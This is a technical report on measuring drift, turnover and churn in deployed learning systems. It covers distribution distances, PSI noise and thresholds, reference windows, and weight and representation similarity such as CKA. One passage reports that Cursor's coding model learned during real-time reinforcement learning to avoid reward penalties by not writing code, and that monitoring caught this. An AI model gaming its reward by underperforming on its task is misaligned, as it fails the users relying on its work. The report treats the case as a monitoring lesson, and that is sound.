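# Drift and turnover metrics for monitoring deployed learning systems

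## What changes in a deployed learning system

Drift and turnover metrics measure how much a machine-learning system, or the data it works on, has changed since an earlier time. Operators use them after deployment, when people depend on the system's output. A spam filter receives new kinds of spam, and a chat assistant gets a longer memory, a different prompt or new weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Any of these changes can make last month's test results a poor guide to this month's behaviour. NIST, the US standards institute, considers monitoring after deployment crucial to the wide adoption of AI.

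Monitoring is popular, but the evidence that it works is limited. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 academic and industry sources. Of the 78 that present a method or tool, 45 give no formal evaluation, and only nine test theirs in live production.

### Inputs, state and behaviour

Three things describe a deployed learning system at a time t: the inputs it receives, its state Sₜ, and its behaviour, meaning the outputs that follow from inputs and state together. State is everything the system carries from one use to the next and can change: weights, stored memories, rules, the index it searches for documents, running statistics such as a moving average. An update turns one state into the next:

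Sₜ₊₁ = U(Sₜ, Dₜ)

Dₜ is the new data and U is the update procedure, which may be a full training run, a line added to a memory file, or nothing. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (du Preez, Beling and Cody, 2024) uses a similar scheme. It describes a learning system at two successive times by its data, inputs and outputs, and defines the system's "knowledge" as a relation between data and parameters. State is broader than this knowledge because it also includes things that nobody trains.

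Changes outside the weights can affect a deployed system's behaviour, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* shows. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, the company's programming assistant, had got worse, and the company traced the complaints to three changes. Engineers had lowered the default for how much the model reasons before it answers. A bug wiped earlier reasoning from resumed sessions at every turn instead of once. And a new line in the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) capped the length of replies; one evaluation later showed a 3% drop from prompt changes of this kind. None of the three changed the weights, so a monitor that compared only weight files would have missed them all. An engineer's edit to a prompt isn't learning in any ordinary sense, but it belongs in U because it changes the system's behaviour.

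The following example and all its figures, here and later in the report, are invented. A company runs a support-ticket assistant built on a language model. The assistant routes each ticket to a department and decides whether the customer gets a refund. Every week, engineers fine-tune it (train it a little further) on staff corrections to its decisions. It also keeps 1,000 past cases in memory and consults similar ones before deciding. Each new case replaces an old one. The company allows wrong refund decisions on at most 2% of tickets.

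Drift is a change over time in inputs, state or behaviour, measured as a distance from a reference. The rate of change is that distance per unit of time, per update or per interaction. A rate means little without its unit, because a system that updates five times a day and one that updates weekly can move the same distance per update but very different distances per month.

Turnover is the share of discrete stored items gained or lost between two times. If new cases replace 80 of the assistant's 1,000 cases in a week, the assistant has lost 8% of its old memory.

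Churn is the share of identical inputs on which two versions of a system give different outputs. If engineers run the same 500 old tickets through last week's version and this week's, and 30 decisions differ, churn is 6%. Engineers can't tell from churn which version was right about those 30 tickets. The 500 tickets form a probe set, a fixed set of inputs that engineers run repeatedly so they can attribute changes in output to the system rather than to the inputs.

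### How the state changes, and how often

A frozen model has the update rule Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ. Du Preez and colleagues point out that freezing a model assumes the world after deployment will look nearly the same as the training data. Their running example is health-insurance fraud, where dishonest providers alter their prices, prescriptions and treatments to avoid detection. A frozen detector can catch less and less of this fraud even though its weights stay the same.

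When a system is retrained on a schedule, its weights change at each release and stay fixed in between. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, says language model providers usually put out one named release every few months. The ticket assistant follows the same pattern with weekly fine-tuning. Scheduled releases make monitoring easier because each change has a clear before and after, and engineers can save both versions.

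In online learning, the learner updates its weights from each new example, or from small batches, as the data arrive. It is difficult to decide how much the learner should forget. For example, a fraud detector that retains everything is slow to learn new types of fraud, but one that adapts too quickly forgets older types that may return.

Commercial systems now come close to this. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor updates Composer, its coding model, as often as every five hours. Each cycle collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, and tests the result before release. Strictly, this is still a schedule, though a very fast one. The updates also caused drift. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and it could avoid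 penalties by not writing code, so training pushed it to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. The team noticed the change in editing rates through monitoring and revised the reward.

A language-model agent can change a great deal with no training of the language model at all. Cost and complexity keep most such agents on fixed weights, according to *Memento-Skills* (2026), and the adaptation happens in an external memory. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, write out the mechanism. Their agent keeps a bank M of past cases, each a record of a situation, an action and the reward that followed. In a new situation s, the agent retrieves a case c with probability μ(c | s, M), and the language model then chooses an action a with probability p(a | s, c). Adding up over all the cases c in M gives the agent's behaviour:

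π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) · p(a | s, c)

The agent then adds the new experience to the bank, so that Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ ∪ {(sₜ, aₜ, rₜ)}. The weights behind p stay fixed, but the bank grows at every step, and the agent's behaviour can change as it grows.

Suppose the ticket assistant has two relevant cases for a complaint about a late parcel and is equally likely to retrieve either one. The model grants a refund 90% of the time when given the first case and 20% of the time when given the second, so the overall chance of a refund is 55%. Now a third case is added that resembles the second and also leads to a refund 20% of the time. If the assistant is equally likely to retrieve any of the three, the overall chance falls to (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3, or about 43%.

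An agent with a "frozen" model may still train other parts. In one version of Memento, training also adjusts a small network that selects the cases, so μ changes as well as M. *ENGRAM* (2026) sorts agents by whether they update weights, memory or both, and doesn't count training such a selector as updating the model. That seems fair for classifying research, but a monitor should still count the selector as state, because a new selector can change the answer just as a new case can.

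In the ticket assistant, both the weights and the memory change. *ENGRAM* addresses when such systems should train on stored experience and when they can then delete the external record. A lesson that moves from memory into the weights is counted as a lost item in the turnover metric, though the assistant may act on it exactly as before.

### What a monitor can record

Drift and turnover metrics are calculated from inputs, snapshots of the system's state, outputs and the correct answers (ground-truth labels), which usually arrive later. Naveed and colleagues list eleven kinds of signal in their review, including input features, predictions, traces of an agent's steps, user activity and ground-truth labels. None of the eleven is a snapshot of the system's own weights or memory. Teams that want to measure drift in state may well have to start by saving copies that their monitoring tools don't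 require.

Correct answers, or labels, are scarce. The assistant decides on a refund within seconds, but whether the decision was right may become clear only when a customer appeals or a staff member audits the ticket. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists the shortage of labels as an open problem in its field.

For any signal, the metric consists of a reference, a current reading, a distance between them and a threshold. *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2023) divides drift detection in data streams into four stages. A detector selects the windows of data to compare, reduces each to a descriptor such as a histogram, computes the dissimilarity between the descriptors using one of many possible formulas, and converts the result to a usable scale, often with a statistical test. The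 monitor raises an alarm if the result passes the threshold. The same form applies to the system's state. For example, last Monday's list of stored cases can be the reference, today's list the current reading, and the share of Monday's cases missing from today's list the distance.

The choice of reference window, the period or snapshot used for comparison, can determine whether an alarm sounds. The window can be fixed or can roll forward with time. Suppose refund requests rise by one percentage point a week as a share of all tickets, and the alarm threshold is five points. With a rolling window of the previous week, the distance is always one point and the alarm never sounds, whereas the distance from a fixed window at the start passes five points in the sixth week. Naveed and colleagues make the general point that the same metric can lead to different operational conclusions under different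 baselines and thresholds.

### Kinds of shift

X is the input and Y is the correct output. P(X) is the distribution of inputs, and P(Y | X) is the distribution of correct outputs for a given input.

Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images differ in brightness and contrast, but the correct label for a bicycle is the same. Label shift is a change in P(Y), the mix of correct answers, while P(X | Y), the distribution of inputs for each answer, stays the same. For example, a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu in winter, but the symptoms of flu are the same as in summer.

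Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X). *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) gives tax reform as an example. A taxpayer whose affairs haven't changed may no longer be compliant after the reform.

"Concept drift" has a broad and a narrow sense. Webb and colleagues define a concept as the whole joint distribution P(X, Y), so for them any change in the data is concept drift. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) also uses the broad sense, and calls a change in P(Y | X) "real drift". The narrow sense is more useful in monitoring because it shows when labels are needed. According to the 2026 framework, a monitor can detect changes in P(X) without labels but typically needs labels to detect changes in P(Y | X).

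A factory example from Webb and colleagues shows why. Products a and b each make up half of the output, and 10% of each are defective. The factory then halves product a's defect rate to 5%. P(X) is unchanged, so an input monitor detects nothing, but P(Y | X) has changed. The overall defect rate has also dropped, from 10% to 7.5%, but this is not label shift as defined above, because product a's share of the defects has fallen from a half to a third. Real changes often affect several of these quantities at once.

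Naveed and colleagues found concept drift monitored in only two of their 94 sources, the fewest for any property they tracked, despite the attention it gets in theory. A likely reason is that labels are scarce and arrive late.

Regime change is a lasting move from one statistical pattern to another, rather than a passing fluctuation. When a large office opens beside a bus route, weekday ridership rises and stays up, whereas on a day of heavy snow it falls and then recovers. Deciding whether a change is lasting requires a minimum duration. Webb and colleagues count a pattern as stable only after it has held for such a period, but they leave the length open because it differs between fields. A monitor therefore cannot distinguish a regime change from a passing fluctuation on the first day.

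Sources disagree on whether seasonal changes count as concept drift. Hinder and colleagues class a pattern that returns each year as recurring drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) reserves the term concept drift for changes that nobody could foresee, which would exclude the December rush at a shop. The second definition has some merit for alarms, since staff who expect the rush gain little from a warning about it.

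### Movement and bounds

A bound is a stated limit on behaviour, such as a maximum error or violation rate, that the system must satisfy. A railway that undertakes to run at least 95% of its trains on time has set itself one. The ticket assistant's bound is the 2% limit on wrong refund decisions. A bound is easy to confuse with the alarm threshold on a drift metric, but the threshold concerns how far something has moved, and the bound concerns how badly the system may perform. (Showing that a system meets its bound takes a statistical argument of its own.)

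Whether a system has changed and whether it is still within its bounds are separate questions. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) observes that machine-learning systems model outside processes that never stop changing, so a shift need not mean that anything is wrong.

In an example week, fine-tuning changes 6% of the assistant's decisions on the probe set, and the assistant loses 8% of its old memory. Wrong refund decisions fall from 1.5% of tickets to 1.2%, so the assistant is further within its bound even though it has changed.

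Suppose the company cuts its refund period from 30 days to 14 on a Monday, and nobody tells the engineers. Customers write in about the same things as the week before. The next fine-tuning run is days away, and the memory takes in no new cases that day. The assistant gives the same answers on the probe set as before, so churn is zero. Wrong refund decisions jump to 4% of tickets, twice the limit, but every metric on inputs, state and outputs is unchanged from Sunday. If the first audited tickets come back three weeks later and set off the alarm, the detection delay is three weeks.

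## Measuring the distance between two periods

A drift metric expresses the difference between the reference period and the current one as a number. Statisticians have many such metrics, and which of two changes is larger can depend on the metric used. Banks mostly use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether today's loan applicants still resemble the people whose records were used to build a credit model.

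Suppose that 50% of the support tickets in the reference window concern deliveries, 30% billing and 20% returns, and that the current shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. With pᵢ for the reference share of category i and qᵢ for its current share,

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) · ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

Deliveries contribute (0.40 − 0.50) × ln(0.40/0.50) = 0.022, billing contributes nothing, and returns contribute (0.30 − 0.20) × ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.041. PSI is therefore about 0.063. Deliveries and returns both changed by ten percentage points, but returns contribute almost twice as much because they started from a smaller share.

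### Distances between category shares

PSI is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, one in each direction:

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

For the ticket mix, KL divergence is 0.0305 from old to new and 0.0324 from new to old, so anyone who reports it has to state the direction.

PSI and KL are never negative, and both can be infinite. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, point out that PSI is infinite whenever a category appears in one period and not in the other. Engineers often replace the zero with a small number, but the result then depends on that number. If gift cards make up 5% of current tickets and none of the old ones, they add 0.19 to PSI when 0.1% replaces the zero and 0.31 when 0.01% does. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, use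 a version of the formula that skips any category with no current records. This keeps PSI finite, but a category that falls from 20% to nothing then adds nothing to it directly.

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence avoids the problem by comparing each period with the average of the two, mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2:

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ · ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence lies between zero and ln 2, about 0.69. Its values tend to be small and hard to interpret. For the ticket mix, it is 0.0078, about an eighth of the PSI, so a team that applies a PSI cut-off to JS will rarely see an alarm.

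Total variation is easier to explain:

TV = ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

The total variation distance between two ticket mixes runs from 0 to 1 and equals the smallest share of tickets that would have to change category to turn one mix into the other. Here it is 0.10. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend its complement, the overlap Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ), because bank staff with no statistical training can understand it. Here the overlap is 90%.

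All four measures depend only on each category's share, not on how different the categories are. If 10% of a shop's customers shift from the thirties age group to the forties, the total variation is the same as if they had shifted to the eighties.

### Distances for amounts and text

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic uses the order of the values. Let F(x) be the share of reference values at or below x, and G(x) the same share for current values. Then

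KS = max |F(x) − G(x)|

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and it runs from 0 to 1. *On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) notes that it stays the same under any increasing transformation, so refund claims give the same KS in pounds as on a logarithmic scale. However, KS doesn't reflect how far the claims moved. It also makes little sense for categories without a natural order. If four departments' shares change by −5, +5, −5 and +5 points, KS is 0.05 in that order but 0.10 if the two falling departments are listed first.

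The Wasserstein distance does take account of how far values move:

W = ∫ |F(x) − G(x)| dx

The Wasserstein distance, W, is the average distance that values must move to turn one distribution into the other, in the data's own units. It ranges from zero to the full width of the scale. If 1% of refund claims rise from £20 to £1,020 and the rest don't change, W is £10, while total variation and KS are only 0.01. If every claim rises from £20 to £21, W is £1, while total variation and KS are both 1, their maximum.

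Rare extreme values can dominate the Wasserstein distance W. *Quantitative bounds for Markov chain convergence* (2011) gives an example in which a share 1/n of the probability sits at the value n and the rest at zero. As n grows, the distribution approaches a single point at zero in total variation, but its Wasserstein distance from that point stays at 1 because a share 1/n of the probability must move a distance n.

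A ticket is a piece of text, and somebody has to sort tickets into categories before any of these formulas can apply. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) needs only a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two records are. With x and x′ drawn from the reference period and y and y′ from the current one,

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 · E[k(x, y)]

where E stands for the average. If nothing has changed, tickets from different periods resemble each other as much as tickets from the same period do, and MMD is zero. The simplest kernel is 1 for two tickets in the same category and 0 otherwise. For the ticket mix it gives 0.38 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.35 = 0.02, so MMD is about 0.14. With any kernel that stays between 0 and 1, MMD can't exceed √2.

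To estimate MMD² from samples, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives a formula that averages the kernel k over all pairs of distinct records. For text, engineers usually convert each ticket into a list of numbers and choose a kernel whose value falls as two lists get further apart. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) used such a kernel on images and set its width to the median distance between records. The MMD depends on these choices, so a value of 0.14 means little by itself. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the sample size, and Rabanser and colleagues ran their kernel tests on no more than 1,000 new records. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) has since reduced the computation with an approximation.

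A classifier trained to tell old data from new is another way to compare text. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the procedure. Engineers label equal numbers of reference tickets 0 and current tickets 1, shuffle them, and train a classifier on one part of the pile to predict the label. They then measure its accuracy on the rest:

accuracy = correct guesses / n

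where n is the number of test tickets. If nothing has changed, accuracy stays near 50%, with a variance of 1/(4n). The expected accuracy of a useful classifier lies between 50% and 100%. For a classifier that sees only the ticket's category, the best strategy is to guess "old" for deliveries and "new" for returns. It gets 55% right, which is a half plus half the total variation.

The classifier test needs part of the data for training. With 200 tickets per window and half of the 400 held back for testing, Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula gives even this ideal classifier only a 41% chance of detecting the ticket shift at the 5% level. A PSI test on all 400 tickets has roughly a 60% chance. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes classifier tests as unsuitable for small data sets because they lose data to training. A classifier test can also detect differences that are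 irrelevant to drift. For example, if the ticket number stays in the data, the classifier can use it to separate the periods perfectly.

Engineers can read the tickets that the classifier most confidently labels as new. Rabanser and colleagues suggest getting correct answers for those tickets and checking whether the deployed model does badly on them.

According to *On integral probability metrics, φ-divergences and binary classification* (2009), total variation, Wasserstein distance and MMD each correspond to the best performance of a classifier restricted to a particular family of rules. The paper also finds that Wasserstein distance and MMD are much simpler to estimate from samples than KL-type divergences.

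### How much of PSI is noise

Two samples from an unchanged stream of tickets almost never have exactly the same mix, so PSI is above zero even when nothing has happened. Suppose the true share of category i is pᵢ in both periods, and the windows hold n and m tickets. The observed shares, p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ, then differ only by chance. For small differences, ln(q̂ᵢ/p̂ᵢ) is close to (q̂ᵢ − p̂ᵢ)/pᵢ, which gives

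PSI ≈ Σ (q̂ᵢ − p̂ᵢ)² / pᵢ

The squared difference averages pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(1/n + 1/m), the sum of the two shares' sampling variances. Dividing by pᵢ and adding up over B categories gives an average PSI of (B − 1)(1/n + 1/m). The full distribution is approximately

PSI ~ χ²(B − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

where χ²(B − 1) is a chi-squared variable with B − 1 degrees of freedom, meaning the sum of B − 1 squared standard normal variables. The number is B − 1 and not B because the shares must add up to one, which fixes the last share once the others are known.

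With three categories, the chi-squared variable exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. At 200 tickets per window, the 95% level for PSI is 5.99 × (1/200 + 1/200), or about 0.060. At 2,000 tickets per window, it is about 0.006. The reading of 0.063 is barely distinguishable from chance in the smaller windows but about ten times the 95% level in the larger ones.

Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, derive matching results for KL, which has half the noise of PSI, and for JS, which has an eighth. In their simulated tests at the 5% level, with 200 records per sample and no change between samples, PSI gave a false alarm in 5.6% of runs, KL in 6.1% and JS in 4.3%. When the average moved by a quarter of a standard deviation, PSI and KL each detected the change in 32% of runs and JS in 27%. With 1,000 records per sample, all three detected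 it in about 96%.

Sample size matters far more than the choice among the three measures. Karasan and Hekimoğlu present JS as the cautious choice, but they also say that its low alarm rate may reflect a poor fit of the chi-squared formula in small samples. This explanation seems more likely, since the three measures are nearly multiples of one another for small changes.

The paper recommends at least 400 records in the smaller sample and an expected count of at least five in every category. By that standard, the level of 0.060 for 200 tickets is only a rough guide. For smaller samples, engineers can use a permutation test, in which they shuffle the records between the two windows many times and see how often chance produces a PSI as large as the real one. (One figure in the paper needs care. For ten categories and samples of 500, it gives a theoretical average PSI of 0.018, but its own formula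 gives 0.036.)

### Where 0.1 and 0.25 came from

Most users of PSI compare the reading with fixed thresholds of 0.1 and 0.25 instead of calculating a noise level. Potgieter and colleagues trace these thresholds to a 1994 text by Lewis, the earliest reference to PSI they found. In Lewis's example, a PSI below 0.10 calls for no action, a value between 0.10 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a value above 0.25 signals a material change that may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis gave no statistical hypothesis to go with the thresholds. In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use them without considering how often they produce false alarms or miss changes.

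The cut-offs have since spread to general-purpose software, with some variation. Minitab's *Details about the Population Stability Index (PSI)* calls 0.1 a moderate difference and 0.2 a severe one. It sensibly advises users to consider how well the thresholds correspond to model performance. But it claims that PSI tends to rise with sample size, whereas the chi-squared formula shows that PSI for an unchanged population tends to fall as the sample grows.

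A cut-off of 0.1 matches the 5% noise level when each window has about 120 records with three categories, or about 340 with ten. Smaller windows exceed it by chance too often. With ten categories and 200 tickets per window, an unchanged mix does so about 35% of the time. In large windows, the cut-off can miss real shifts. At 2,000 tickets, the shift from deliveries to returns is far beyond chance, but its value of 0.063 falls in Lewis's "no action" band.

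Potgieter and colleagues tested the 0.25 cut-off by simulation, treating the reference shares as known exactly. With 50 records, ten categories and no change, PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of runs. With 500 records and a real shift whose true PSI was 0.1, it reached 0.25 in fewer than 0.1% of runs. They count both results against the cut-off, but the second is a weaker objection because PSI approaches its true value as the sample grows, and 0.1 is below 0.25. Whether a shift of that size justifies rebuilding a model is a business decision.

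Replacing the cut-offs with a significance test can flag trivial changes when samples are very large. Du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a bank whose customers go from 50% to 50.5% male, with 100,000 customers in each sample. Hardly any bank would care about this change, but their test gives a p-value of 0.15%, meaning that chance would produce so large a difference only 0.15% of the time. The calculation treats the original 50% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both samples raises the p-value to about 2.5%, which is still significant at the usual 5% level.

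Potgieter and colleagues propose testing against a tolerance instead. The bank decides in advance how far any category's share may move, say five points, and then tests whether the change exceeds that limit. In the ticket example, the standard error of the change in the deliveries share is about five points at 200 tickets per window and 1.6 points at 2,000. The observed change is ten points, so engineers can be confident that it exceeds a five-point tolerance only with the larger windows. This approach suits monitoring better than a bare significance test because someone has to state how much change matters before the data arrive. The error rates here apply to a single comparison, so a monitor that repeats the test every week needs a stricter rule.

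### From distance to rate

If the ticket mix takes ten weeks to move by 0.10 in total variation, its net rate of change is 0.01 per week. But the mix might have moved further than that and come back. Webb and colleagues therefore distinguish a drift's magnitude, the distance between its start and end, from its path length, the total distance covered along the way. They define the average rate as path length divided by duration.

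Suppose returns rise steadily from 20% to 30% of tickets over five weeks while deliveries fall by the same amount, and both shares go back to their starting values over the next five. The path length in total variation is 0.20, an average of 0.02 per week. The net displacement is zero, so an engineer who compared only the first and last weeks would miss the change.

Path length needs a suitable distance measure. Webb and colleagues prefer a metric, for which the direct distance between two points never exceeds the distance through a third. Total variation and the square root of JS are metrics. PSI is not, and adding up its readings can greatly understate the change. If the ticket mix moves from 50/30/20 to 40/30/30 in ten equal weekly steps, the ten weekly PSI readings add up to only 0.0063, a tenth of the 0.063 between the first week and the last. This happens because PSI behaves roughly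 like a squared distance, so halving a step cuts its reading to a quarter. Splitting the same change into smaller steps would bring the total even closer to zero. The ten weekly readings of total variation add up to 0.10, which equals the total variation between the first week and the last.

Sampling noise inflates the measured path length because every comparison adds a positive amount. With 200 tickets sampled a week from an unchanged 50/30/20 mix, total variation between consecutive weeks averages about 0.054. Over 20 weeks, that adds up to a path length of about 1.1, even though the mix hasn't changed. With four-week windows, the path length drops to about 0.14. *Understanding Concept Drift* (2017) recommends measuring drift between extended periods, partly because estimates need enough data and partly because comparing at different scales can be revealing. If the path length shrinks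 sharply with longer windows, much of it was probably noise or brief fluctuation.

### Distance against time lag

Ecologists face a similar problem when they ask whether year-to-year changes in a meadow's mix of species have a direction. The codyn software package for ecological data includes a function that compares species composition between samples at increasing time lags. The method is easy to apply to tickets. An engineer computes the distance between every pair of weeks, averages the distances for pairs one week apart, two weeks apart and so on, and plots the averages against the lag. The table shows three invented patterns, measured in total variation.

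| Pattern in the ticket mix | 1 week apart | 13 weeks | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady drift of 0.002 a week, no sampling noise | 0.002 | 0.026 | 0.052 | 0.104 |
| No change, 200 tickets sampled each week | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Yearly cycle, returns ten points above and below average, no sampling noise | 0.008 | 0.090 | 0.127 | 0 |

When distance is plotted against lag, directional drift gives a rising line, fluctuation around a stable mix gives a flat one, and a cycle gives a curve that returns to its starting level after a full period. If each week's change goes in a random direction, the distance still rises, but only in proportion to the square root of the lag. At 200 tickets a week, noise would hide the steady drift in the table except at long lags.

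A single lasting jump also produces a rising curve. If the mix jumps by 0.10 halfway through a 20-week record, only one in 19 of the pairs a week apart spans the jump, but all the pairs ten weeks apart do. The average distance climbs from about 0.005 to 0.10, much as it would under gradual drift. To distinguish the two, the engineer can plot each week's distance from the first week, which shows a step for a jump and a slope for gradual drift. Long lags also call for some caution, because few pairs of weeks are that far apart and the same weeks appear in many of them.

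### Choosing the reference window

A rolling reference can miss a slow drift that a fixed one catches, even when the total change is very large. Suppose two percentage points of tickets move from deliveries to returns every week, and the windows are large enough to ignore sampling noise. Total variation between consecutive weeks is 0.02, which stays below a weekly limit of 0.05. After 20 weeks, deliveries have fallen from 50% of tickets to 10% and returns have risen from 20% to 60%, a total variation of 0.40 from the start.

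Moving a rolling reference further back makes slower drift detectable. Comparing each week with the week four weeks earlier gives a reading of 0.08, which is above the limit. In general, a rolling reference L weeks back with a limit of c never detects a steady drift slower than c/L per week, so for any L, some drift is too slow to detect.

A fixed reference also has drawbacks. Once the company has accepted a lasting change, such as a new product that brings more returns, the distance stays high and the alarm keeps sounding. A further shift can even lower the distance if it moves back towards the old mix. Engineers can start a new reference after each accepted change, but doing so too readily turns the reference into a slow rolling window. Keeping the original reference as well lets them track the total distance.

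A fixed reference should also be large, because its sampling error affects every later comparison, however many current tickets arrive. With three categories and a reference of 200 tickets, the 95% noise level for PSI can't fall below about 0.030.

Seasonal cycles cause problems for both fixed and rolling references. Under the yearly cycle in the table, a fixed reference from the peak of the returns season gives a total variation of 0.20 half a year later, though nothing unusual has happened. A rolling weekly reference keeps the distance low throughout the cycle, but it also misses slow drift. The usual solution is a seasonal reference, which compares this December with last December, or this Monday with earlier Mondays. At a lag of 52 weeks, the cycle in the table adds nothing to the distance, while the steady drift of 0.002 a week adds 0.104.

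A seasonal reference needs at least one full cycle of data, which a newly deployed system doesn't have. An unusual year, such as one with a postal strike, distorts the comparison for the following year. If the reference moves forward each year, a lasting change shows up for 52 weeks and then disappears from the metric, because last year's data now include it. Averaging several past years reduces the effect of an unusual one, and keeping a fixed copy of the first year's data keeps lasting changes visible. Data around movable holidays need to be aligned by holiday rather than by calendar date, since Easter can fall in March one year and in April the next.

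## Measuring change in weights and internal representations

Input metrics can't show whether the system itself has changed, so engineers save a copy of each version and compare the copies. They can compare the weights, the activations (the numbers units inside the network produce for a given input) or the probabilities the model gives to possible outputs. To compare activations or probabilities, they run both versions on the same probe set.

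### Distance between weights

Let θ₀ be a list of all the weights in the reference version and θₜ the same list for the current version. The relative weight distance is

‖θₜ − θ₀‖ / ‖θ₀‖

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A value of 0.01 means that the weights have moved by 1% of their overall size. The calculation is cheap and needs no probe set.

The distance can be large even when the system behaves exactly as before. Take a tiny network with one input and two hidden units, whose input weights are 1 and 3 and whose output weights are 2 and 5. If each unit applies a function h to its weighted input, the network computes

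f(x) = 2·h(x) + 5·h(3x)

Swapping the two units only changes the order of the terms in the sum, so f stays the same. But the list of weights changes from (1, 3, 2, 5) to (3, 1, 5, 2), a distance of √(4 + 4 + 9 + 9), or about 5.1. The relative distance is 0.82.

Swapping units is one case of a more general symmetry. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) point out in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse leaves the output unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the saved weights and moves them in small steps, so it is unlikely to swap units. The problem is worst for systems retrained from scratch, because two training runs can produce similar networks with their units in a different order.

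A small weight distance can also mislead. Suppose a simple model grants a refund when 0.500a − 0.499b is above zero, and a ticket has a = b = 1. The score is 0.001, so the customer gets the refund. If an update lowers the first weight to 0.498, the score becomes −0.001 and the model denies the refund, although the relative weight distance is below 0.3%. If many tickets lie this close to the threshold, a tiny update can change many decisions.

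### Similarity of activations

Suppose engineers run n probe tickets through a layer with d units and record the activations in a table X, with one row per ticket and one column per unit. They do the same for the new version to get Y, and subtract each column's average. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is again the square root of the sum of squared entries. The formula compares how the two versions relate the tickets to one another. The table XXᵀ holds a similarity score for every pair of tickets in the old version, and YYᵀ holds the scores for the new one. CKA is 1 if the two tables match apart from their overall scale, and 0 if they have nothing in common. The corresponding drift is 1 − CKA.

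Reordering the units, rotating the activations or rescaling them all by the same factor leaves CKA unchanged, so the network with swapped units scores exactly 1. Kornblith and colleagues deliberately didn't make CKA invariant to every invertible transformation, and they prove that such an index would give the same score to any two layers whose activations on the n probe inputs are linearly independent. That can happen whenever a layer has at least as many units as there are probe inputs, and a language model's layers often have thousands of units.

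The Procrustes distance rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what remains:

min ‖Y − XR‖² = ‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗

Here R ranges over all rotations and reflections, and ‖·‖∗ is the sum of a matrix's singular values (the amounts by which it stretches space along its main directions). Scaling both tables to size 1 first keeps the result between 0 and 2.

CKA gives much more weight than Procrustes to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose a layer's activations vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1, and an update removes the variation in the smaller one. CKA falls only to 0.99995, a drift of 0.005%. The Procrustes similarity, ‖XᵀY‖∗, where X and Y are the activation matrices before and after the update, each scaled to Frobenius norm 1, falls to 0.995, a drift of 0.5%. The loss could matter a great deal if the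 smaller direction encoded whether a customer had already received a refund.

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found that CKA can miss harmful changes to the internal representations of BERT, an early language model. They removed directions of variation from BERT's last layer one at a time, smallest first, and noted when each metric exceeded the typical distance between two copies of BERT trained from different random starting points. CKA exceeded this threshold only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that used the layer to identify a sentence's sentiment had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. Procrustes exceeded its threshold at about 85% of directions, when accuracy had fallen to 70%.

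The comparison understates how useful CKA could be for monitoring. A monitor compares a version with its predecessor, and the two normally differ much less than separately trained networks do, so engineers could set a far lower threshold.

### Criticism of CKA

A single probe input can also distort CKA. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which moving one example in one of two identical sets of activations brought CKA almost to zero, although the classes remained as easy to separate as before. This can happen because an example far from the rest has very large similarity scores, which outweigh the other scores in the comparison. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari et al., 2023) likewise concludes that CKA can often be changed without substantially changing what a model does.

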